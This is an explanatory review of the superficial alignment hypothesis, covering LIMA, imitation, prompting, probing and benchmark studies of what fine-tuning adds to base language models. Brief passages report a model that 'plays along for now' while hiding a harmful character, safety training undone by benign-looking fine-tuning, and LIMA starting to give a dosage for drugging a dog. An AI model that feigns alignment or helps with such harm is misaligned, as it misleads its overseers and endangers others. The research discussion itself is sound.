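# The superficial alignment hypothesis: what fine-tuning adds to a pretrained language model

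## The claim and the LIMA experiment

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a large language model acquires almost all of its knowledge and skill in its first and largest stage of training, on raw text. The later training that turns it into an assistant, on this view, mostly settles what form its answers take. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta AI, named the hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). They backed it with an experiment in which they trained a chatbot on only 1,000 example answers and had people compare it with the leading products of the day.

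A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next one. Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces a whole passage, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next token well across a very large body of web pages, books, code and forum posts. A base model has only been pretrained, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with four more questions, since many web pages look like that.

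Post-training is all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts the next token, but on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT.

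In this literature, "alignment" means only turning a base model into an assistant, and an "aligned model" is the result, whether or not its values are good. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues prefer to call such models "adapted", to avoid confusion with AI safety, and keep the hypothesis's name only for historical reasons.

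### Three claims in one

According to Zhou and colleagues, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it answers people. A base model can continue any of the kinds of text it was trained on, including rants, exam papers, encyclopedia entries and patient explanations. On this view, alignment training picks out one subdistribution, the patient explanations. They infer that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to teach it.

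That makes three claims:

- (a) Knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining.
- (b) Alignment training selects a format for answering.
- (c) A small set of examples is therefore enough.

The LIMA experiment tests only (c) directly. If 1,000 examples had produced a poor assistant, that would have counted against the hypothesis, although a defender could still have replied that formats are harder to learn than expected. Success is less informative, because a small set could be enough for other reasons. The examples may teach the model a new skill, in which case (c) is true and (a) is false. They may also teach the model when to refuse a request, which is not a format in the ordinary sense, and that would count against (b). Or the test used to judge whether 1,000 examples were enough may have been too easy.

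That last possibility matters a lot because the LIMA paper never defines what counts as tuning a model sufficiently. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly complain that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" are undefined. Without definitions, supporters have offered arguments that seem unrelated, and critics have supplied their own definitions.

### A thousand examples

The experiment started from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half from science and technology sites and half from the rest, such as cooking and travel. They kept only top answers with a score of at least 10, then filtered for style by removing answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, used the first person, or referred to other answers. Another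 200 examples were wikiHow articles, with the title as the prompt and the article as the answer. A further 150 came from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts, and 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks.

The authors wrote the remaining 200 examples themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the authors answered these with partial or full refusals that gave reasons. Across the whole set, they wanted highly varied prompts with answers in a consistent style, a design that roughly reflects the hypothesis.

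LIMA's training set contains about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from wikiHow, based on the average lengths listed in the paper. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) puts the pretraining data of the 65B model at 1.4 trillion tokens, or nearly two million for every token in LIMA's set. Stack Exchange made up 2% of the pretraining mix, with the answers to each question sorted by score, so pretraining already included roughly 28 billion tokens of people answering questions. "Selects" is therefore a fair description of what alignment training did, at least for the format.

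Training used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. It ran for 15 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32 examples. The authors then chose a saved version of the model from between the fifth and tenth epochs, based on its answers to 50 held-out prompts. This works out to only about 150 to 310 weight updates to the base model.

They chose by hand because the usual automatic measure was misleading. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT graded its answers higher. One would expect this if training was narrowing the model down to one way of answering, so it fits claim (b), though some ordinary overfitting could also have occurred.

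### What the raters preferred

For the main test, the authors used 300 prompts, 70 from the forum AskReddit and 230 written by a second group of authors. They admit that this group had significant contact with the group that wrote training examples. Crowd workers compared an answer from LIMA with one from another model and marked one as significantly better, or neither. The other models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its older DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, and Alpaca 65B, which the authors made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples.

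| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred | LIMA equal or preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |

Such tests are usually summarised by the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. LIMA's win rate against GPT-4 was 18%. The 43% reported in the abstract also includes ties, and raters preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts. Results were similar with GPT-4 as the judge, which preferred LIMA's answer to its own on 19% of prompts.

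The authors also graded 50 of LIMA's answers on their own scale. Half were excellent, 38% passed and 12% failed. On 20 prompts with no similar task in the training set, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. The sample is small, but LIMA was clearly doing more than repeating its training examples.

To find out which properties of the training data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller LLaMA 7B on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, Stack Exchange data filtered for quality scored 3.83 and unfiltered data scored 3.33. wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question, scored 3.49. They attributed its lower score relative to filtered Stack Exchange to a lack of diversity, but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data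 16-fold, from 2,000 to 32,000 examples, brought no improvement.

The flat line for quantity is the paper's most direct support for claim (c), but the grading rubric weakens it. ChatGPT was to give a 5 to an answer that was complete and insightful but poorly organized, and a 6 to one that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Because the top mark depends on layout, scores will naturally level off once a model has learned layout.

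Two smaller trials are better evidence that the base model already had the abilities in question. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 live chats it lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. The authors added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of turns rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In preliminary work, LIMA had also done poorly on requests that specified the structure of an answer. After six examples of such requests were added, it could write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, though none of its fine-tuning examples contained a marketing plan.

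The 30 dialogues seem to have elicited the model's ability to hold a conversation, meaning they made it reliably show an ability it already had. It is hard to believe that so few examples could teach this from nothing. The evidence is still thin, with ten chats in one trial and a few test questions in the other.

The safety results were weaker. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving signs, LIMA suggested Benadryl and started on the dosage. Training on 13 refusals was enough for LIMA to turn down some openly bad requests, but it handled disguised ones much less reliably.

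### What the ratings leave open

Zhou and colleagues concluded that their result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, and that pretraining matters more than large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. This conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with DaVinci003, which lost to LIMA even though only DaVinci003 had gone through RLHF. But OpenAI built DaVinci003 on its own base model. If LLaMA 65B was the better base for these prompts, LIMA could have won even if RLHF had greatly improved DaVinci003.

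Alpaca 65B is the only rival with LIMA's base model, and it had no RLHF either, so the study's one clean comparison is between 1,000 carefully prepared examples and 52,000 machine-written ones. But careful preparation may not explain LIMA's advantage. According to *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a Llama 2 7B model trained on just the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers beat one trained on LIMA's set by 46% to 28%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Judges seem to prefer long answers, and LIMA's filters had removed short ones from its Stack Exchange data.

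LIMA does not compare a single base model before and after each stage of training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison the same month with LLaMA 7B. Human judges compared each version's responses with DaVinci003's on 805 instructions. The base model won about 7% of the time. SFT on 10,000 examples raised the win rate to 44%, and SFT on 52,000 examples did no better (41%). RLHF on top of the 10,000-example version raised it to 55%.

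Most of the gain came from SFT, and more SFT data added nothing. Both results fit claim (c), but RLHF then added 11 points. Dubois and colleagues found that answers became much longer with RLHF and that their crowd workers preferred longer answers, so the extra points may partly or even mostly reflect style.

*MetaAI*, an early critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, called the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading". Its main complaint was that LIMA had not been run on benchmarks, standard tests with known answers in subjects such as law, medicine or programming. The post also objected to counting ties as near-victories, since a tie meant only that neither answer was significantly better. To remove the ties, its author assumed that raters' preferences follow a bell curve with a band of indifference around zero, and worked out how much of the curve lay on each side of zero. This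 gives LIMA a win rate of 29% against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. Discarding the ties instead lowers the figure against GPT-4 to 24%.

These numbers support a weaker claim than the abstract makes, but LIMA still comes out slightly ahead of DaVinci003. The post's criticism on safety is stronger. The paper tested only LIMA on the sensitive prompts, so nobody could tell whether 80% was good or bad for 2023.

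*MetaAI* also argues that the hypothesis is probably false, because a small set of good answers cannot rule out bad behaviour. A harmful character who plays along for now would have written the same answers, so training on them cannot exclude that character. One commenter replied that the hypothesis does not claim to rule anything out. The post's author answered that the argument was aimed at the corollary, and conceded that "sufficiently" might only mean giving safe answers 80% of the time. The two were partly talking about different things. A company can turn a base model into a pleasant assistant with a few examples and still have no assurance about how it will behave under pressure. LIMA is evidence only that a few examples can produce the pleasant assistant.

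Other commenters defended the choice of human raters. One pointed out that test questions leak into training data and that many benchmarks are badly made. Another noted that alignment training does not usually raise scores on knowledge tests, which is true and is also what claim (a) predicts. Benchmarking LLaMA 65B before and after fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples would have tested that prediction. Zhou and colleagues did not report such a test, nor did they compare LIMA with a base model given only a well-written prompt. Other researchers later benchmarked models trained on LIMA's dataset.

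### Style without substance

Later in 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley ran both kinds of test on the same models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested whether a weak open model could catch up with ChatGPT by imitating it. The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers from the web, including some 50,000 shared conversations, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of them. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers write that the quality surprised them at first.

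On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Performance improved with a bigger base model but not with more imitation data.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and a second sample from ChatGPT 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for base LLaMA to 98% for that imitation model. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of a reinforcement learning method has the same layout as ChatGPT's, from the opening overview to the closing summary, but is wrong throughout. Raters who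 lack the expertise or time to check can easily miss such errors.

If a model can nearly match ChatGPT in crowd workers' ratings while knowing far less, then LIMA's similar results against Bard and DaVinci003 are poor evidence of comparable ability. They support only a weaker version of claim (c), that a small set of examples is enough to produce answers that people like at a glance.

But the same result supports claim (a) more strongly than anything in the LIMA paper does. Even after fine-tuning on the largest imitation set, which was 200 times the size of LIMA's, the models had about as much knowledge as they had after pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues drew the same conclusion, describing fine-tuning as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge. The figures on lists and tone also fit claim (b), at least for SFT. They did not try reinforcement learning and acknowledged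 that it might have done more.

One of their results fits the hypothesis less well. Besides the broad imitation data, they made a narrow set of about 6,000 short factual questions in the style of Natural Questions, with ChatGPT's answers. Training on this set raised LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, well over half of the way to ChatGPT's. The model may have absorbed new facts from the answers, which would mean that fine-tuning can add knowledge when the data is designed to teach it. Or it may only have learned to give the short replies that score well on the test. In that case, the benchmark partly measures format, and the drop from 20 to 15 after training on chatty conversations may not mean that the model lost any facts.

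## Comparisons of base models with their aligned versions

Comparing a base model with the assistant its developer made from it is a more direct way to see what alignment training changes. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison token by token.

### Counting the tokens that change

The aligned model first writes a whole answer, always taking its most probable next token. At each position in that answer, the researchers give the base model the prompt and the answer up to that point, then check how highly it ranks the token that the aligned model chose next. If that token ranks first, the base model would have written the same token there. They call a token "shifted" if it ranks below third.

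Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 prompts with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. On average, the aligned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, its second or third choice at 14.5%, and a lower choice, which they call a shifted token, at 7.8%. Across three pairs of models, two of them tuned with SFT alone, they reported a slightly smaller share of shifted tokens, 5% to 7%.

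Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", the "1" that starts a list, and the "Remember" that introduces closing advice. Words of refusal such as "sorry" and "cannot" also shifted often, but factual content mostly did not. In one answer about a dog breed, the two models agreed on the tokens for the name "Chihuahua" and for details of its weight and length. The differences also faded quickly, and soon after the fifth token the aligned model's choice was on average within the base model's top five.

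This is good evidence for claim (a), at least for factual knowledge, because the base model can supply the facts once the answer is under way. But the percentages overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model is always given the aligned model's text so far and never has to continue from its own choices. If the 22% of disagreements were spread evenly, a base model writing alone would match the aligned model's first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777 to the tenth power), and after the first mismatch it would be writing a different text. Since the real disagreements cluster at the start, it would usually diverge even sooner.

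Some tokens also matter much more than others. If a user asks for something dangerous and the aligned model opens with "I cannot", the base model will probably agree with most of the refusal that follows, though it might have complied if it had written the response from the start. The two models could therefore agree on 95% of the tokens and still behave in opposite ways. Much of any text is also easy to predict from what comes before it, such as the second half of a long word, so even two unrelated models would agree fairly often.

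### A prompt in place of training

If a base model mainly lacks the right opening, a prompt might supply it. In-context learning means steering a model with examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions for an assistant (a "system prompt") and three questions with sample answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and mostly use numbered points, like ChatGPT's, and the third is a refusal.

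GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety on 200 harmful ones. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after Meta's RLHF. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with only a bare question-and-answer template, 4.33 with URIAL and 4.47 after RLHF.

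The graders reward clarity and engagement, and URIAL's examples were clear and engaging, so some of its advantage was inevitable. But URIAL also beat the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B on factuality. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered yes, while the fine-tuned version answered no. Fine-tuning may have removed some of the model's knowledge, as it seemed to in the imitation experiments of Gudibande and colleagues. Lin and colleagues note that coding, mathematics and agents may still need tuning, and their prompted models were weak at the first two.

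The URIAL prompt was much less impressive on other models and a different test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Many of the scores for prompted models came from URIAL's own code repository, so the comparison was unlikely to be biased against it.

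| Base model | First turn: URIAL / tuned | Second turn: URIAL / tuned | Average: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

On the first two models, which also appeared in the original URIAL paper, the prompted base model scores nearly as high as the tuned version. On the newer Llama-3-70B and on GPT-4, whose base version OpenAI made available to the researchers, it scores more than two points lower. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the prompted base model's first-turn score barely changed, while the tuned version's rose by 1.6 points. These scores cannot show whether Meta's post-training had begun to add something that three examples cannot, or the prompt had stopped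 drawing out what the base model could do.

For GPT-4, the gap is 1 point in the first turn and 4 points in the second. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, so the base model had none to imitate. When Zhao and colleagues put two-turn examples in the prompt, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to as high as 6.71, closing a little over half of the gap to the tuned version's 7.73.

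In a further experiment, the researchers gave base models the same single-turn examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Adding more examples to the prompt made second-turn answers worse, eventually worse than with no examples, while fine-tuning on the examples made second-turn answers better. The examples contained no follow-up questions, so they are unlikely to have taught the models to answer them. The base models probably had the ability to converse already, and the prompt interfered with it. A failure of prompting is therefore weak evidence against claim (a).

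Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin's team had used temperature 0, which means always choosing the most probable token, and a repetition penalty. Under those settings, a newer Mistral-7B base model (v0.2) scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. With more random sampling, the base model did much worse, while the tuned model's score stayed about the same. It seems that the base model often ranks a decent continuation first but leaves a lot of probability on bad ones, and that fine-tuning removes this probability. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues meant by selecting a subdistribution.

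Another of their tests fits claim (b) even better. They deleted the questions from URIAL and left only the three answers. The same Mistral model scored 6.94, practically the same as with the full prompt. Giving it the questions without the answers lowered the score to 5.90, below the 6.52 it got in this test with no examples. The prompt apparently showed the model what an answer looks like. The content of the examples still mattered, since the score fell to 5.04 when the researchers paired each question with the answer to another one.

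### Hints about the answer

A prompted base model can score well without giving the same answers as the aligned model. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the answers directly. They used 7B versions of Llama 2 and Mistral and two sets of open-ended questions, 434 on controversial topics and 50 from LIMA's data.

They first looked at what alignment removes. An aligned model's answers to the same question resemble each other more than a base model's do, which could mean that tuning suppresses some views or facts. But on LIMA's questions, the base-model content missing from the aligned answers was mostly unhelpful. On the controversial questions, base Llama 2 usually argued yes or no, while the chat version tended to present both sides in one longer answer, so views that had been spread across several answers now appeared together. Presenting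 both sides is a decision about content, so this change goes somewhat beyond format, but it requires no new knowledge.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers, measuring overlap as the share of word stems that two answers have in common. On the controversial questions, the best of five answers from base Llama 2 had an overlap of 0.11 with the chat model's answer when the prompt contained no examples, 0.24 with URIAL, and 0.26 when the example answers came from the chat model. Adding hints about the content raised this to 0.31, compared with an average of 0.36 between two of the chat model's own answers to the same question. On LIMA's questions, the overlap was 0.33 with hints, compared with 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. They conclude that aligned behaviour can be recovered from base models without fine-tuning.

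However, the hints supply part of the answer, because each one was GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. For the renewable energy question, which served as an example in the prompt, the summary names all ten energy sources that the chat model had listed. A base model that gets such a summary is given the content of its answer, and it will share many words with the original by expanding the list. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the best of five base-model answers against an average pair of chat answers. The overlap on the controversial questions, averaged over all five base-model answers, was 0.25.

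Without the hints, GPT-4 rated the base model's helpfulness on those same questions at 4.41 when the prompt contained the chat model's answers to similar questions. With the hints it scored 4.38, and the chat model scored 4.78. The hints made the answers more like the chat model's but no better. So a 7B base model can come close to the chat model's quality on such questions by prompting alone. Lake and colleagues point out that larger models might behave differently, and their questions left out coding and other tasks with a narrow range of right answers.

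### Retraining only the last layer

Prompting experiments and token counts examine only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) studied its internals. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a final linear layer converts the result into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze everything in base Llama 2 except that final layer, which they trained to reproduce the token probabilities of Llama-2-chat. This training can change which words the model prefers given the earlier layers' output, but not how those layers process text. They call whatever the final layer can learn in this way "superficial knowledge". Their definition depends on where in the network the knowledge is learned, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues' depends on the length of a program.

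| Test | Size | Base | New final layer | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new layer recovered all of the measured gain in safety. Across the two model sizes, it recovered an average of 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. These figures may be a little too high, because Chen and colleagues trained the layer on questions from the same collections as the tests.

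Their example from the mathematics test is a word problem about a bakery. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model ignores the quantities and adds the three prices to get $203. With the new final layer, it works step by step and correctly finds the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly adds them up to $894. Llama-2-chat takes the same steps and gets the right total, $694.

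Most of the improvement here came from a change of style. Once the model set out its work in steps, it could do multiplications that it had skipped before, which is a clear case of elicitation. But the last mistake remained even when the researchers gave the base model Llama-2-chat's own correct working. The base model's first choice for the leading digit of the total was still 8, while the chat model preferred 6. Under Lin and colleagues' method, this is one disagreement among several, most of them about wording and layout, but it determines whether the answer is right. The last layer could not fix it, so something in the earlier layers must have changed during post-training. We cannot tell from the experiment whether that change was a new skill or a more reliable use of an old one.

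The perfect safety score offers limited reassurance. If changing the last layer is enough to make a model refuse, refusing may depend on little more than the first few words. This kind of safety training also seems about as easy to remove as to restore. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a small dataset that other researchers had designed to break its safety training without any harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 96%. They then added a simple linear correction to its output, which they had learned earlier by comparing the original chat model with its base, and the rate fell to 8%.

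### What the model represents and what it answers

A change confined to the last layer is shallow by definition, but real post-training can alter every layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) examined where these changes matter in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. It compared each model's answers with those of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones, the information is present inside the model, whatever the model answers.

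One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The scores below measure how well true statements are separated from false ones. Zero is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means the model tends towards the wrong answer.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
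| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Every base model contained the information, but four of the six used it badly or not at all, and post-training corrected their answers. The two Gemma base models had little tendency to answer "True" or "False", so their low scores are less certain. In Apertus and OLMo 2, a probe trained on plain statements got the negated ones backwards. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not", and the base models' answers may have followed the same signal.

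Post-training usually made performance worse on a second task, in which Laubrock asked the models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes could separate the two kinds of text, and so could simple word counts. The base models' answers were mostly poor, and after post-training they were worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. Gemma 3 12B's score on textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. The size of the drop varied a lot with the model and the wording of the question.

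To locate the change, he built hybrids from the lower layers of one version of a model and the upper layers of the other. The change clearly was not confined to the end of the network, because the upper layers did not determine the hybrids' results. On the textbook summaries, a version of Apertus with its first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one judged authorship at least as well as the base model. For the negated statements, the repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16. Some hybrids scored better or worse than both of the versions they were built from, so the exact layers are uncertain.

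Laubrock also tried to cause such a change. He fine-tuned base OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. With the labels, the model scored 2.18 on a separate set of newspaper texts, compared with −0.06 without them. Probes found about as much information as before, so the labels seem to have taught the model which of its existing information to use. On short chat messages, where the signs of AI writing are different, the same training made its answers worse than chance.

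These results support claim (a) much more than claim (b). The base models already had the information, as (a) predicts, but post-training improved their answers rather than their format. The models chose between the same two words before and after post-training, and the score depended only on which word they favoured, so learning to answer briefly could not have raised it. One could define "format" broadly enough to cover this improvement, but the term would then cover nearly any change in behaviour, and claim (b) would have very little content.

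Even the support for (a) is stronger for knowledge than for capabilities. A probe is trained on labelled examples to read the model's internal activity, and the base model had no such training. Base Apertus contained the information needed to judge negated statements but could not judge them when asked. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed how the middle layers encoded the statement. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's encoding of the statement at layer 12 into the base model, this alone produced 82% of the repair. Whether the base model already had the ability, or only the information needed for it, depends on how one defines a capability.

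## Fine-tuning experiments scored on benchmarks

If post-training only determines the form of a model's answers, benchmark scores should jump after the first few examples and then stay flat. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this prediction in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. Scores rose quickly at first, but in mathematics they were still rising after thousands of examples.

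### More examples, higher scores

The researchers fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, using 100 to 10,000 examples. The tasks were school math word problems (GSM8K), programming, following instructions that a program can check (such as a ban on commas), and "multihop" questions, where the model must find one fact to look up another.

Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

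P = a × D^(1/b)

The constants a and b differ by model and task. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the formula gives an accuracy of 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, the whole training set. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The formula cannot hold beyond about 280,000 examples, where it reaches 100%, but claim (c) looks wrong for mathematics within the tested range.

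The hypothesis looks better for programming, where b is 23.43. Ten times the data multiplies accuracy by only 1.10, so the formula gives 33% accuracy after 100 examples and 40% after 10,000. Whether a small set is enough therefore depends on the exponent, not just on whether accuracy follows a power law.

The same curves support claim (a). Llama-3-8B, the better base model, scores 36% after fine-tuning on 100 mathematics examples, far above the about 22% that Llama-2-7B reaches after 7,500, or 75 times as many.

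To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. The training answers followed a fixed format, a chain of sub-questions and answers and then the final result. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. The paper also reports that reasoning errors correlated more closely with the total number of mistakes than formatting errors did. This correlation is weak evidence, and less convincing than the difference in timing, because GPT-4o looked only at wrong answers, and a wrong answer in the right format nearly always contains a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic.

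Raghavendra and colleagues also ran the benchmark test that the LIMA paper lacked. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself.

| | LIMA's examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o prefers | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multihop questions, GPT-4o prefers | 20% | 57% |

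On mathematics, GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA paper's instructions, overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA-trained model, which was usually wrong. That model wrote like a chatbot, while the more accurate model wrote terse working. Win rates are not always this misleading, since GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model on multihop questions. Part of the accuracy gap in mathematics may come from format, because LIMA's examples did not teach the model to set out its working in short steps.

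### A hundred new facts

Claim (a) is that knowledge comes from pretraining, so Raghavendra and colleagues tried to add new knowledge afterwards. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends, and called the set Facts100. Each event came with a direct question and a multihop question. For example, one event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was which artist had that song, and the multihop question was who that artist's father is.

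They compared the base model with a "reasoning-tuned" copy, first fine-tuned on 2,700 older questions, most of them steps towards multihop answers. These questions covered none of the new events. Each model then received the events either through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

| Model | How it received the events | Direct questions | Multihop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Not at all | 8% | 12% |
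| Reasoning-tuned | Not at all | 32% | 27% |
| Base | Fine-tuning | 65% | 37% |
| Reasoning-tuned | Fine-tuning | 81% | 55% |
| Base | In the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Reasoning-tuned | In the prompt | 86% | 71% |

The direct questions are a poor test of the fine-tuned models because the models had trained on those questions. The multihop questions were new to them, and fine-tuning on the events raised the reasoning-tuned model's score from 27% to 55%, so it had stored new facts in its weights and could use them.

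This contradicts the strict version of claim (a) stated in the paper, that knowledge is learned "entirely" in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely", and a hundred facts are very few next to what a model learns from trillions of tokens. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can add knowledge when its data contains some, but not that turning a base model into an assistant normally does so.

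Even with the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered only 34% of the multihop questions correctly, so missing knowledge was not its only problem. Training on LIMA's examples raised that score to 48%, and the reasoning-tuned model reached 71%. Both fine-tuned models had become better at using a fact that fine-tuning had not taught them. Before it received any events, the reasoning-tuned model answered 32% of direct questions correctly, and some of those answers must have come from lucky guesses or from facts already learned in pretraining.

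### Teaching or eliciting

When a score rises slowly with more data, fine-tuning could be eliciting an ability the model already had or teaching it a new one. If a model gets each step of an eight-step problem right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve 43% of such problems. At 95% per step it will solve 66%, though it has learned no new kind of step. That improvement might take thousands of examples. The slow gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found are therefore strong evidence against (c) for reasoning tasks, but much weaker evidence against (a).

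The distinction also matters for safety testing, because a model may have an ability that its developer fails to elicit but someone else could find. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate the two cases and calls the question essential for evaluating capabilities and safety.

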